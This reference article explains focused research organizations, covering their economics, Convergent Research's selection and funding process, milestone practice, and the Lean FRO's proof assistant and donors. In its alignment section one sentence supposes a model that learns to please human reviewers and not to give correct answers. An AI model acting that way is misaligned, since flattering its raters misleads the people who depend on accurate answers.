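# Focused Research Organizations and the Alignment and Verification Projects That Might Suit Them

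## What a focused research organization is and what gap it is meant to fill

A focused research organization (FRO) is a nonprofit team, run like a startup for a fixed number of years, that builds one research tool, dataset or method for other people to use. Its staff work full time under a chief executive. At the end of the term, the organization closes or turns into something else, and its product passes to a maintainer such as a foundation, company or public body. E11 Bio, one of the first FROs, is developing an imaging system that it hopes will cut the cost of mapping brain wiring a hundredfold. The Lean FRO maintains software in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check.

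The idea came out of brain mapping. Adam Marblestone, Sam Rodriques and Andrew Payne tried to start large mapping projects while working in the neuroscientist Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT, but found that nobody funded engineering teams of the size they needed. Rodriques argued for a new kind of organization in the last chapter of his 2019 doctoral thesis. In 2020, Marblestone took up a fellowship at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington policy group, and interviewed scientists in dozens of other fields, who described the same gap (MIT, 2025).

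The founding document, *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* (Rodriques and Marblestone, 2020), appeared in September of that year. It proposed that the next US administration create sixteen FROs, four a year, for about $1 billion in all. Each would operate outside universities and government laboratories. It would have to be transformative, which in the memo mostly means making later research cheaper, faster or more reliable, and focused, with a concrete design goal, an end date and renewal only in exceptional cases. Private donors funded FROs before the government did. In 2021 Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that incubates FROs and finds donors for them. NSF, the main US funder of basic science outside medicine, has now announced $1.5 billion over ten years for independent teams on similar lines.

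### Why some tools go unbuilt

The argument for focused research organizations starts with how universities give out credit. A doctoral student needs a thesis, a postdoctoral researcher needs papers, and a professor needs grants, which depend on more papers. Building a shared instrument or a large dataset takes a dozen people several years of calibration, documentation and repeated testing, little of which is publishable. Rodriques and Marblestone conclude that academic rewards favor individual credit and discourage systematic teamwork. The funding system reinforces this emphasis on individuals. Watney points out in *Using X-Labs to Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*, a paper for the think tank Institute for Progress, that most US federal science money goes through mechanisms designed for individual investigators.

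Bigger grants don't necessarily help. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Mid-scale science*, a guide for donors, when a US agency funds a research "center", twenty or more professors at several universities usually share the award, and each gets enough for roughly one student or postdoc. Such a center may pay for as many people as an FRO employs, but they work in separate laboratories for different bosses. That arrangement suits open-ended discovery but works poorly for building a single instrument, and university pay scales make it hard to hire the chip designers or software engineers who might integrate the work. Similarly, academic researchers write software prototypes but lack the incentive, staff and money to maintain them.

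A startup can hire engineers at market wages and assign them all to one product. But it needs revenue, or a believable case for future revenue, and many research tools offer neither. *Focused Research Organizations* (Wu, 2023) describes the leftover work as "neither profitable nor publishable".

The economics behind this is the theory of public goods. A public good is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to keep anyone from using, so its maker captures little of its value. Suppose a dataset costs $35 million to produce and would save each of 200 laboratories $300,000 worth of work. The total benefit would be $60 million, a net gain to society of $25 million, but no single laboratory would spend $35 million to save $300,000. A company might try to sell access. If each laboratory could find only $50,000 in its grant budget, and half of them borrowed a colleague's copy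 or did without, the company would earn $5 million and lose $30 million. To break even, it would have to collect $175,000 from each of the 200 laboratories, or 58 percent of the value the dataset creates. Even then, the price would shut out any laboratory with a smaller use for the data, although serving one more user costs almost nothing.

*Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) traces the general result to Kenneth Arrow, who showed in 1962 that private firms underinvest in research because knowledge has these public-good traits. Arrow's result is a reason to fund research, but it doesn't determine who should receive the money. In the invented case, a donor could get the dataset by giving $35 million to a university, provided the university could produce it. The public-goods argument therefore explains only why the money must come from donors or governments,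 and the case for a new kind of organization depends mainly on the claim about academic teams.

Prizes would be a poor way to fund a focused research organization. Clancy and colleagues suggest that funders choose a mechanism by asking whether they can describe the work, say what would count as success, and identify the most capable people to do it. Prizes require a precise definition of success and leave competitors with the risk of failure. A new nonprofit with no other income can't pay five years of salaries in the hope of winning a prize at the end, so somebody has to choose the team and fund it in advance.

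Much of the evidence that the gap exists consists of examples, and most of the people who supply them promote FROs. In *A New Model for Science*, Cvitkovic, Marblestone and colleagues (2022) name three tools that cost far more to develop than their makers could have recouped by selling them to academic laboratories and young companies: the Neuropixels probe for recording from neurons, the TensorFlow library for machine learning, and UK Biobank, which holds health histories and genetic data from almost 500,000 people. UK Biobank, an independent charity that runs rather like a startup, illustrates the value at stake. By 2022 it had 28,000 approved researchers in 86 countries, who had published 4,600 papers.

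But all three of these tools exist, and no FRO built them. TensorFlow came from Google, which had its own reasons for giving it away. The examples show that markets for research tools work badly, but also that companies and charities sometimes fill the gap. They can't show how many tools nobody built. For that, Convergent relies on asking scientists what is missing. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, a 2025 essay by Marblestone, Gamick and two co-authors, gives a rough count of 100 to 200 missing capabilities across the sciences that would call for something like an FRO, and describes the work behind this count as early.

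### Size, cost and term

The same essay describes a typical focused research organization as having 10 to 30 full-time employees and a budget of $20 million to $50 million, and lasting three to seven years. The 2020 memo had proposed $25 million to $75 million over five to seven years, so these organizations have turned out a little smaller and more flexible than first proposed.

A mid-range team of twenty people working for five years provides 100 person-years of work, so a $35 million budget allows $350,000 per person-year. That has to cover salaries, rent, equipment, materials, computing and administration. The figure would be higher for a team that starts with four people and takes two years to reach twenty. Not every combination of team size, duration and budget within the ranges is practical. Thirty people working for seven years on $20 million would have about $95,000 per person-year,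 too little to employ many engineers at industry wages. Ten people working for three years on $50 million would have about $1.7 million per person-year, which makes sense only if most of the money goes into hardware or experiments.

Actual spending looks close to the middle of the range. Convergent has spent almost $400 million building a dozen FROs, according to *NSF experiments with new kind of science funding*, a 2026 IEEE Spectrum article. That is roughly $33 million each, though several are still running. The article puts a typical NSF project at around $200,000, which would pay for one member of an FRO for seven months at the rate above.

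Cvitkovic and colleagues give several reasons for fixing the term. A donor who knows the end date needn't fear being asked for money indefinitely. The staff have less reason to stretch the mission to keep their jobs. The founders can spend their time building because most of the money is promised at the start. Rodriques has since warned against taking that last point too far. In FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, an interview with him and Marblestone, he says founders often make the mistake of thinking they can concentrate on building and ignore publishing and fundraising, which both bring the feedback that a startup would get from its customers. He also treats five years as a guideline, so a mission that needs three or seven years should have them.

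### How the form differs from its neighbors

| Form | Who does the work | What keeps it going | Main difficulty with a shared research tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | A professor with students and postdocs | Papers and grants | Little credit for teamwork or upkeep; hard to hire engineers |
| Startup | One full-time team | Investors, then customers | Must charge for, or otherwise capture, the value it creates |
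| ARPA program | Separate teams at universities and companies, under a program manager | A government budget | No single team owns the whole product |
| Permanent institute or national laboratory | Long-term staff | A standing budget | Slow to assemble a new team for a newly noticed problem |
| Megaproject | Large institutions in concert | Political commitment over many years | Too large and too rare for most tools |
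| FRO | One full-time team of 10 to 30 | Donors or a public funder, for a fixed term | Must find a home for the tool when the term ends |

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and its civilian imitators give their program managers unusual freedom. The managers pay outside groups to work on parts of a problem and move money between them as results come in. An FRO costs about as much as a DARPA project but puts everyone on one payroll, whereas DARPA's engineers still work for their universities and firms, each on a separate piece. Rodriques and Marblestone argue that a single payroll aligns the team more tightly than a program manager can from outside. The memo also suggests that an FRO might take over a project once a program at one of these agencies has shown that it could work.

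Permanent institutes, such as Germany's Max Planck institutes or Britain's Turing Institute, are better than an FRO at anything that needs to last, such as running facilities that researchers will want for decades. Marblestone and Gamick call such centers indispensable, and complain only that they aren't well equipped to put together an interdisciplinary engineering team quickly when somebody notices a new gap. An FRO gives up permanence to get that speed, and when it ends, its datasets and software still need to be hosted and maintained.

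Proponents of FROs most often cite the Human Genome Project to show what a shared tool can do, although it was far larger than any FRO. Along with academic research and industrial competition, it helped cut the cost of sequencing a million letters of DNA from over $5,000 to less than a penny in two decades, and whole fields now depend on cheap sequencing. Wu thinks a country may fund one or two projects of that size in a generation. FROs are meant to fill gaps that need smaller projects, though some could also prepare for a megaproject by making a measurement cheap enough that a government would consider doing it everywhere.

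### Could an existing institution do the same work?

A skeptic could accept all of this and still doubt that new organizations are needed. Founding one takes a board, a lease, a payroll and about a year of hiring, all for something that will shut down in five years. National laboratories already have buildings and professional engineers, so the $35 million could go to them instead. IEEE Spectrum reports that some researchers who study science funding make this argument about the US Department of Energy's laboratories, which they see as an existing version of the FRO and which helped produce both the Human Genome Project and the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. The 2020 memo also lends the argument some support. It describes five quantum-research centers, each with $25 million a year, as "FRO-like", and all five are inside national laboratories.

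Marblestone, a proponent of FROs, says in the FAS interview that if an existing institution could do the work with more money, the project probably isn't an FRO. Convergent Research's *About Focused Research Organizations* lists several kinds of proposal that it doesn't regard as FROs, including "Just do what my lab already does, but with more money," a startup idea in search of charitable funding, and a plan to put twenty excellent researchers in a building and let them each follow their own interests.

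This answer is honest, but it makes the general claim true by definition, because it excludes any project that a university could have handled. Someone still has to judge what would have happened to each project without the FRO, which nobody can observe.

A better reply concerns access. Cvitkovic and colleagues concede that national laboratories sometimes run large, focused projects, but argue that an outsider with a good idea can't make a laboratory take it up. Convergent says much the same about the large bureaucracies that a founder would have to persuade, and the memo complains that each new center of this kind has needed an act of Congress. On this view, the existing institution might be able to do the work but won't, or won't soon. That seems a fair description of how large institutions behave. It also means that the case for FROs depends on rules that somebody could change. If a university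 let one project hire engineers at market rates and excused its staff from publishing, a separate organization would lose much of its advantage.

Nobody has good data to decide the matter. Marblestone told MIT that the first tools from FROs are concrete evidence for the model because no other entity could have released them. But that is the very claim in dispute, and he leads the organization that launched the FROs. One specialist interviewed by IEEE Spectrum said there isn't great evidence comparing how different funding mechanisms perform. Rodriques calls the model "still an experiment, or really many experiments". Marblestone would judge FROs over closer to ten years, which means the early 2030s for the first ones, started in 2021.

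### Alignment and formal verification

The first FROs worked in biology, but Marblestone and Gamick now list cybersecurity and the control of AI systems among the problems for which Convergent is considering FROs.

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers train modern systems on examples and feedback instead of writing their behavior line by line, so a system may learn something slightly different from what they wanted. For instance, a model that human reviewers rate highly may have learned to please reviewers, when its developers wanted it to give correct answers.

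Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a program or theorem meets a stated specification. People write these proofs in software called proof assistants, such as Lean. Ordinary testing runs a program on some inputs, while a proof covers every input the specification allows. But a proof is useful only if the specification captures what the programmer wants. If a programmer specifies only that a sorting program must return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement. The specification must also say that the output contains exactly the items that went in.

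Alignment and verification overlap, since some researchers hope to use proofs to keep AI systems, or the software those systems write, within safe limits. But a finished product is much easier to describe in verification. Researchers can write a formal specification for a sorting program, whereas nobody knows how to write one for "does what its users intend."

### Five questions of fit

This reference summarizes the sources' advice to founders and funders as five questions for deciding whether a project suits an FRO. The sources don't contain a single checklist, and neither Convergent nor any government uses these questions as an official test.

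1. Is there a named product? Marblestone tells prospective founders not to propose a general area, a question or a collaboration, and asks instead, "What will you build?" The memo likewise wants each FRO to produce a well-defined tool, a key dataset or a refined process.

2. Does it need one engineering team? Cvitkovic and colleagues say that a project which doesn't require the active management and singleness of purpose of a founder-led startup probably needn't be an FRO. Work that splits neatly into separate papers can stay in separate laboratories.

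3. Would investors and universities leave it undone? Convergent tells applicants to use a laboratory or a startup if either could do the job without severely cutting down or altering the mission. Part of its reasoning is practical, because there is far more venture capital in the world than charitable money for science.

4. Can the team finish in about three to seven years? This is the range that Marblestone and Gamick give. Finishing needn't mean that the whole field has adopted the tool by then, but it does mean that something usable exists.

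5. Will someone use it and keep it afterwards? Marblestone and Gamick say that a proof of concept isn't enough and that a tool needs active users. They urge each FRO to plan from the start for a permanent home, which they sort by web suffix into ".org", ".gov" and ".com".

A good proposal can answer the questions about the product, the team and the schedule, and a reader with technical knowledge can check the answers. The other two questions, whether people will use the tool and whether investors would fund it, require predictions. Strong evidence of future users is also a reason to suspect that somebody could sell the tool, in which case investors might have paid for it. The best candidates have many keen users with little money, or users who benefit so indirectly that nobody can charge them. A tool may also have no commercial prospects when donors commit their money but plenty by the time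 it works, so that the FRO was needed at the start but might not be by the end.

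## Convergent Research: how projects are chosen, funded and steered

Convergent Research started in 2021 with money from Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organization of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Schmidt Futures also funded several FROs. Marblestone became chief executive, and Gamick, the first operations hire at the brain-implant company Neuralink, became chief operating officer. Marblestone will move to an advisory role on December 1, 2026, according to Convergent Research's *A mission control for frontier technology*, so the practices described here may change under his successor.

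Convergent describes its job as "mission control." Its staff look for missing tools, recruit founders, introduce them to donors, and then sit on the boards of the resulting FROs, which do the research.

### Asking scientists what is missing

A project usually begins with roadmapping, Convergent's term for asking specialists what holds their field back. Convergent does this through interviews, workshops, literature reviews, fellowships and white paper competitions. Convergent Research's *About us* lists questions such as which technologies would help several fields at once, which constraints a new method might get around, and what scientists would attempt if money and coordination were no obstacle. One workshop and the resulting white paper cost about $60,000.

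Few scientists have an answer ready. Tom Kalil, then chief innovation officer at Schmidt Futures, explained why in Tyton Partners' *How Schmidt Futures is Innovating Philanthropic Funding for Scientific Advancement (Part 2)* (2023). Researchers didn't ask themselves what they would do at the head of a $50 million nonprofit, he said, for the same reason that nobody spends three months planning how to use lottery winnings. Marblestone and Gamick had the same problem. A scientist with experiments to run and papers to write has no reason to sketch a large engineering project unless someone credible might pay for it. The interviews therefore prompt some of the ideas they are meant to collect. This helps with finding projects but makes it harder to tell how much demand existed beforehand.

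Marblestone and Gamick choose among ideas using a "tech tree", a diagram borrowed from strategy games in which simple capabilities branch into more complex inventions. They prefer to fill gaps near the trunk, where one new tool would support many later ones. So many sciences depend on mathematics that they guessed better infrastructure for it would be widely useful, which led them to Lean. Mathematics had seemed an odd place to spend engineering money, since much of it needs only pen and paper. They also try to predict how a tool would reach its users, and they drop any project that an existing institution could do.

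In April 2025 Convergent published some of what it had collected as the Gap Map, a public database that covers 20 fields and draws on hundreds of conversations. Each entry links a gap in research to a "foundational capability" that might fill it, and lists relevant companies, nonprofits, funding programs, papers, prototypes and individuals. Founders can use these lists to see who has already started, which helps them judge whether investors and universities would leave the work undone.

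The entries in Convergent Research's *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0* vary a great deal. A team could plainly build some of them, such as an open dataset of the measured mechanical, thermal and electrical properties of millions of material samples, or hardware locks that prevent unauthorized use of DNA synthesizers. An AI architecture inspired by the human brain is closer to a research field than a product. Progressive taxation of revenue from AI is a policy, and cryosleep for interstellar travel is at best a distant hope. Convergent Research's *About*, the page that explains the database, describes the map as neither comprehensive nor a prioritized roadmap, and presents it as a way to start conversations. The map works well enough for that purpose, but a count of its entries would not show how many FROs the world needs.

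### Finding a donor before writing the full plan

Founders can also send in their own ideas. Convergent Research's *Get involved* sets out what happens next:

1. The founders submit a proposal of a few pages. Convergent's staff read it, consult specialists, and go back to the founders with questions.
2. Staff check whether any donor in their network might be interested.
3. If one is, the founders write a long technical proposal with specific milestones and a plan for getting the technology to users.
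4. Outside experts review the proposal, and the founders revise it. Much of this review concerns how exactly researchers would use the product.
5. Donors commit the money, and the organization hires its team.

Convergent also consults experts on dangers to society, and says it has turned down three or four potential FROs because they could do too much harm. It may also reject a project for going straight for the biggest intellectual or commercial prize in a field. Convergent warns founders against this because the tools that would help everyone make progress are often unglamorous.

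Convergent matches FROs with donors rather than financing them itself. Donors can take part at three levels. A gift of $10 million or more can anchor a new FRO, either one from Convergent's catalog of reviewed ideas or a future one in an area the donor cares about. A donor giving $1 million or more can join an existing anchor donor, often on condition that the project makes adequate progress, or pay prospective founders to test their idea full time. Gifts of $10,000 or more support the search for projects.

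Under this arrangement, a proposal that interests no donor stops at a few pages, and nobody writes the detailed plan that might have shown how good it was. Outside reviewers come in later, when a donor is already interested, to examine and improve one plan. The published process has no step in which they rank finished plans against each other, as a government panel would. Marblestone told FAS that outside experts had extensively reviewed all of Convergent's FROs and that their advice was valuable. But he thinks a committee shouldn't design such a project, because committees remove the unusual ideas that make it worthwhile.

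Looking for the donor first is practical, because a long technical proposal may take founders months, and most of them would waste that time if Convergent asked for the proposal before it had any idea who might pay. But it also means that donors' interests shape which FROs get started. The public-goods argument is that donors should pay for what markets neglect. Yet a gap could be important and well suited to an FRO and still go unfilled because nobody in a network of a few dozen donors cares about it.

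Convergent says its first FROs were mainly in biology because that was what its staff knew. It is now deliberately widening that expertise. In September 2026 the recruiter EQL Tech advertised for a partner to build a portfolio in "AI resilience", by which Convergent means society's ability to benefit from AI while withstanding its risks. Convergent Research's job notice, *AI Partner*, lists possible subjects including formal verification, independent evaluation of AI systems, the governance of computing power and defenses against biological threats. The partner will decide what goes into the portfolio, and within six months should have moved at least one founding team toward a plan that donors could fund. Convergent also says that philanthropic and public funders are now committing serious money to the area. An alignment or verification project therefore has a better chance there today than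 it would have had in 2021, partly because the field has grown more urgent and partly because someone at Convergent will have the job of finding it a donor.

Rodriques calls the current process "somewhat ad hoc". He would like government agencies to run open calls with funding publicly set aside for the winners. Founders would then know the timetable and criteria before they started, and good founders without connections to philanthropists might apply.

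### Where the money comes from

Convergent Research says it has secured almost $400 million from more than 30 individuals and institutions since 2021. The page that explains the Gap Map gives an earlier figure of more than $300 million over four years for ten projects. IEEE Spectrum reported the $400 million as money spent, but "secured" may include commitments for future years. The average of $33 million per organization is therefore better read as a rough budget than as a record of costs.

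Convergent thanks nearly fifty funders by name. They include large foundations such as Wellcome, Sloan and Simons, and individuals such as Ken Griffin and Alex Gerko, who both made their fortunes in financial trading. The list also includes two US agencies, the energy research agency ARPA-E and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Several other funders have a strong interest in the risks of AI, among them Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Beneficial AI Foundation. The OpenAI Foundation is listed too. The list doesn't give amounts, so a reader can't tell whether most of the money comes from a handful of donors. That would matter a good deal to an FRO that needed more money in its fourth year.

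The list also includes companies. Harmonic, for example, develops AI that does mathematics, so it has a direct interest in good proof software. A company that expects a large enough benefit may contribute even though its competitors will enjoy the result for free, so the simplest version of the public-goods argument, in which each user waits for somebody else to pay, doesn't always hold. Such gifts can help an FRO, but they probably won't cover its whole cost.

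### What it would cost to fill every gap

Marblestone and Gamick count 100 to 200 gaps. Filling them at $20 million to $50 million each would cost between $2 billion (100 projects at $20 million) and $10 billion (200 at $50 million). A middle case of 150 projects at $35 million would cost $5.25 billion.

Convergent has raised about $80 million a year. At that pace, it would need 25 years to raise $2 billion and 125 years to raise $10 billion. When NSF announced its Tech Labs program for independent research organizations, FAS put the funding at up to $1 billion. If all of that went to FROs, it would pay for 20 to 50 organizations in this price range. Philanthropy at its present scale can't raise these sums, and Marblestone and Gamick say so when they call for government partnerships.

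Even these totals are probably too low, because they assume that every project works the first time. If two out of three attempts succeeded and funders tried again after each failure, each gap would take an average of one and a half attempts to fill, and the range would rise to between $3 billion and $15 billion. The totals also leave out the cost of finding projects and of maintaining the tools afterwards.

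The rate at which FROs can be launched may be a tighter limit than money. Convergent Research counts ten FROs launched in the United States and its first two in Britain. That is a little over two a year, and at that rate 100 gaps would take about forty years. By then companies would have filled some of the gaps and scientists would have found new ones. The estimate is too rough to serve as a budget and is most useful for showing the scale of the ambition, which would take several billion dollars and many more incubators than the one that exists.

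### What four years of experience changed

In field notes published in 2025, Marblestone and Gamick list things that went differently from what they had expected. Enough good scientists were willing to give up academic freedom, a chance of tenure, or startup equity to build infrastructure at an organization with an end date, though the two had worried early on that they might not be. These scientists included former chairs of academic departments and people who had helped found corporate laboratories. FROs still have trouble competing with the largest technology companies for some of the best-paid positions.

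Management was harder. Some founders struggled to make important decisions quickly, release something before it felt perfect, or lead a staff that kept growing and changing. Graduate schools rarely teach these skills. The model is based on running science like a startup, but many of the people with the right scientific ideas have never worked in one. Convergent now recommends an executive coach for each leader and wants FROs to hire operational and technical managers from industry early. It also provides some shared human-resources services and mentoring, and has begun to train founders in groups, as in its British residency. Rodriques also warns about large egos, which he thinks are a particular danger for founders with strong ties to academia.

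Raising more money mid-project was also difficult. A team of twenty at $350,000 per person-year spends about $580,000 a month, so a six-month wait for a donor's decision would cost $3.5 million or force the team to shrink. Convergent now presses founders to work out how lean they can be and tries to raise as much of the budget as possible at the start, ideally from several donors. Partnerships can also reduce costs. Forest Neurotech, a brain-computer interface FRO, saved months of work by using Butterfly Network's ultrasound chip instead of designing its own.

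Finally, a working prototype didn't bring users by itself. Marblestone and Gamick came to see an FRO's work as a kind of product development, with all the outside relationships that a company would need. Besides its scientific advisers, each FRO now recruits an "impact committee" of experts who advise it on getting the product into use. Marblestone and Gamick ultimately want a "scaled revolution" in a field, comparable to what cheap DNA sequencing did for biology. They don't expect an FRO to achieve that within its own lifetime, but it has to at least show people in the field a new way to work. Convergent promises that academics and nonprofits will keep free use of an FRO's intellectual property for research, whatever commercial arrangements follow.

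### Separating the risks

Funders often call a project high-risk without specifying what might go wrong. In an interview with the National Academies, Gamick says Convergent distinguishes several kinds of risk. The table pairs the five main kinds she names with the responses that she and the field notes describe.

| Kind of risk | What could go wrong | Convergent's response |
|---|---|---|
| Team and leadership | The founders can't manage the organization or work together | Coaching, mentors, and a board that can change the executive team |
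| Execution | The plan is sound but the work is late or badly coordinated | Managers from industry; objectives for each quarter |
| Technical | The method doesn't work | Expert review, small preliminary projects, and points at which to stop |
| Fundraising | The money runs out midway | Most of the budget in hand at the start, from several donors |
| Transition | The tool works but nobody adopts or maintains it | An impact committee and early planning for a permanent home |

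A project has to get past all five. If it had an independent 80 percent chance of getting past each, it would succeed about 33 percent of the time. Perfecting the technology would raise that only to 41 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Convergent spends so much effort on matters that a scientific review panel might barely discuss.

The breakdown also helps show which risks a new institution can reduce. Gamick points out that a project may be risky in a university because it offers nobody a first-author paper. Most of that risk disappears if the same work moves to an organization that pays people to build the tool. The move doesn't reduce the technical risk that the idea is wrong. Kalil suggests asking whether 20 or 30 people could reach the goal in five years, working on nothing else. If nobody has any idea how to solve the problem, he would rather fund a thousand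 people in a hundred laboratories and hope that one of them has the insight. Much of alignment research would probably fail Kalil's test today, while a verification tool with a clear specification might pass.

For projects in between, Gamick wants to fund more "seedlings", in which a smaller team tests the most basic assumption before anyone commits to a full FRO. If ten proposals cost $35 million each and four depended on a false assumption, testing all ten for $2 million apiece would cost $20 million and could save donors up to $140 million on those four. However, a small team can test only some assumptions. It might find out whether a chemical stain works, but not whether a whole field will adopt the finished microscope.

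### How firm the five-year term should be

Rodriques helped to propose the five-year term but treats it as a guideline. He argues more generally that an organization's form should follow from its mission. He would accept a mission that requires three separate projects rather than one, which stretches the original idea of focus quite far.

Kalil says the fixed term is part of what attracts philanthropists, so Rodriques's flexibility may make projects less attractive to them. A donor can accept a seven-year term if the founders ask for it at the start. A request in year four for three more years is harder to accept, because it looks like the open-ended commitment the donor had hoped to avoid, and the staff who make the request have jobs to protect. Rodriques's advice is easiest to defend when it applies to choosing the initial term, and extensions should need a much better reason.

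He more firmly advises FROs to publish early and to keep talking to funders, even when they don't need money. Regular contact brings feedback and should make it easier to ask for more money midway, because a donor who has followed the work for three years needs less persuading than a stranger. FROs mostly publish preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Marblestone considers journals too slow for an organization in the middle of a sprint.

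### Moving milestones and accountability

Convergent has changed its mind most about milestones. It earlier described FROs as pursuing "prespecified, quantifiable technical milestones" and said that an FRO may change its strategy but never its goals. Many early proposals followed DARPA, which writes numerical targets into its performance contracts. Marblestone and Gamick found that nobody could forecast the right targets years ahead, because the team learned most from what failed along the way. They now recommend a clear final aim, which they call a North Star, and intermediate goals that are specific but can change. The team revises its near-term goals several times a year.

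A team might promise to image a cubic millimeter of brain tissue by month 24 with a particular stain, then discover in month nine a better stain that requires a different microscope. Under a fixed contract, it would have to either continue with the worse method or renegotiate. Under Convergent's newer approach, the team keeps its final aim, such as a hundredfold reduction in cost, and revises the steps toward it.

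A team in trouble can do the same thing, describing each missed target as a lesson and replacing it with an easier one, and a donor without technical knowledge may not notice for years. A startup struggles to hide its problems for that long, because its revenue stalls or investors refuse to join the next round. An FRO has no comparable signal, particularly if it received most of its money in advance.

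Marblestone and Gamick answer that some milestones should stay hard. They advise each FRO to set go/no-go points that test the project's premise and can justify abandoning it early. In the imaging example, one such point might be whether, by month 18, software can trace neurons through the new images with an error rate below a stated limit. Convergent also sits on FRO boards, where it can hold a team to its most critical milestones, approve a change of approach, or help replace executives. Its new AI partner will be a director of several FROs, with a say in funding, hiring and firing.

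This system is reasonable on paper. Its weakness is that Convergent has several jobs at once. It helps design the project, recommends it to donors, coaches the founders, passes information between the team and the funders, and then votes on whether to continue. A venture capitalist on a startup's board has a similar mix of roles, but stands to lose money by backing a failure for too long. Convergent risks its reputation, which could encourage it either to close a weak project or to keep it going. Closing the project would impress donors who might fund the next one, but it would also mean admitting that an organization they had paid for didn't work. The field notes don't name an FRO that stopped at a go/no-go point, so there is little evidence of how strict the boards are in practice.

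Donors who join after the anchor donor have some protection, since they can make their gifts depend on progress. Early publication also helps because it lets scientists with no stake in the project judge the results. With little effort, an FRO could add to these safeguards by publishing its go/no-go conditions at launch, then publishing every later change with the reason for it.

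## The Lean FRO: maintaining a proof assistant for mathematics and software

The Lean FRO publishes a roadmap for each period of its five-year term, and anyone can inspect its software, so outsiders can compare its plans with its results. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean at Microsoft in 2013, founded the organization with Sebastian Ullrich in July 2023. It operates under Convergent Research and had 19 members by December 2025.

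### How Lean checks a proof

De Moura (2025) introduces newcomers to Lean with a definition of odd numbers and a short theorem. An example of that kind fits in two lines:

```
def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
theorem five_is_odd : IsOdd 5 := ⟨2, rfl⟩
```

The first line defines a whole number n as odd if some whole number k makes n equal to 2k + 1. The second line contains a statement, "IsOdd 5", and its proof, which comes after the symbol ":=". The proof supplies 2 as the value of k, and "rfl" has Lean check by calculation that the two sides of the equation are equal. Lean calculates 2 × 2 + 1, gets 5, and accepts the theorem. If the proof had supplied 3 instead, Lean would have calculated 7 and reported an error.

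Before checking anything, Lean fills in what the author left out. For example, the definition doesn't specify what kind of thing k is, so a component called the elaborator works out from the equation that k must be a whole number. The elaborator also translates both lines into a longer, fully explicit notation. In harder proofs, authors also use commands called tactics, which search for some of the steps and write them out in the same notation.

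The result goes to the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks proofs. The kernel treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object that should have that type, much as an ordinary programming language checks that a variable meant to hold a number doesn't hold a word. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) puts the kernel at about 8,000 lines of code. If a tactic has a bug and produces a bad proof, the kernel should reject it, so users have to trust the kernel but not the tactics. They can also export the explicit version and run it through a checker written by someone else in a different programming language, such as nanoda.

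Most authors build on Mathlib, a free library of definitions and theorems that Lean's users began in 2017, rather than starting from nothing as the odd-number example does. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2025) reports that Mathlib has more than 650 contributors and two million lines of code. Someone proving a new result about prime numbers can take the definition of a prime and thousands of known facts about primes from the library.

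### Who paid for the upkeep

Microsoft paid de Moura while he created Lean, but volunteers wrote much of what made it useful to mathematicians. Hartnett's *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future* quotes a contributor who worked on it for 12 hours a day over one weekend. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician who now advises the Lean FRO, similarly describes software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend each taking on one small goal in a large formalization project.

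Volunteers tend to choose work they find interesting. The Lean FRO's first roadmap lists the problems they left: misleading error messages, unexpected slowness, brittle tools, and gaps in the documentation. Academics also have little incentive to fix these problems, because a computer scientist can publish a paper describing a new proof assistant, as happened with Lean in 2015, but can't publish one on each bug fix that follows.

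Selling Lean would have been difficult too. Most of its users were mathematicians and students, and charging them would probably have driven away many of the volunteers who were writing Mathlib. People also want to inspect the software that checks a proof, which favors open code that anyone can copy. So Lean had the traits of a public good, although one large company had paid to invent it.

The Lean FRO thanked four donors in its first-year review: Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the physician Richard Merkin and Founders Pledge. Alex Gerko, the founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave the FRO $5 million in July 2025, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*. He gave another $5 million to start the Mathlib Initiative, a separate organization at Renaissance Philanthropy that supports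 the library.

Gerko's gift to the FRO pays for a team of five engineers to spend three years making Lean easier to use, at about $333,000 per person-year. That is close to the $350,000 per person-year that a mid-range FRO can spend. At that higher rate, all 19 members of the FRO would cost about $6.7 million a year.

Companies began donating later. In February 2026, Harmonic, whose AI relies on Lean to check its answers, announced a gift in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*. The gift would cover about 16 days of the FRO's costs. Amazon made a much larger donation in July 2026. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* calls it the largest single donation in the FRO's history but gives no figure. If that comparison counts Gerko's $5 million gift, Amazon's must be larger. Amazon also employs de Moura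 as a scientist and uses Lean to verify parts of its cloud services.

### What the roadmaps promised and what arrived

In its first year the FRO hired eleven people, launched Reservoir, a registry of Lean packages, and built Verso, a tool for writing documentation. It merged 1,545 changes to the code. Monthly active users rose by 49 percent, and the number of courses that use Lean rose by 89 percent.

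The review also reports some failures. The reference manual was unfinished, the team had been slow to respond to new users' problems, and some of its improvements had caused technical trouble. The team also gave up on one of its five measures, the "overhead factor", because it couldn't calculate it reliably. This factor compares the length of a proof in Lean with the length of the same proof in ordinary prose. According to the first roadmap, it was often more than 20, so a one-page argument could take over 20 pages of Lean. Losing this measure matters because the number of users can rise for many reasons, whereas the overhead factor would have shown whether Lean itself was getting easier to use.

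The Lean FRO's roadmaps for its second and third years contain more specific promises. The table compares some of them with later talks by de Moura and with the Lean FRO's September 2026 roadmap.

| Area | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Build Lean projects faster, with several parts running in parallel | Memory needed to open all of Mathlib fell from 6 to 3 gigabytes in 2025 |
| Documentation | A full reference manual by July 2025 | A manual with broad coverage by the end of 2025 |
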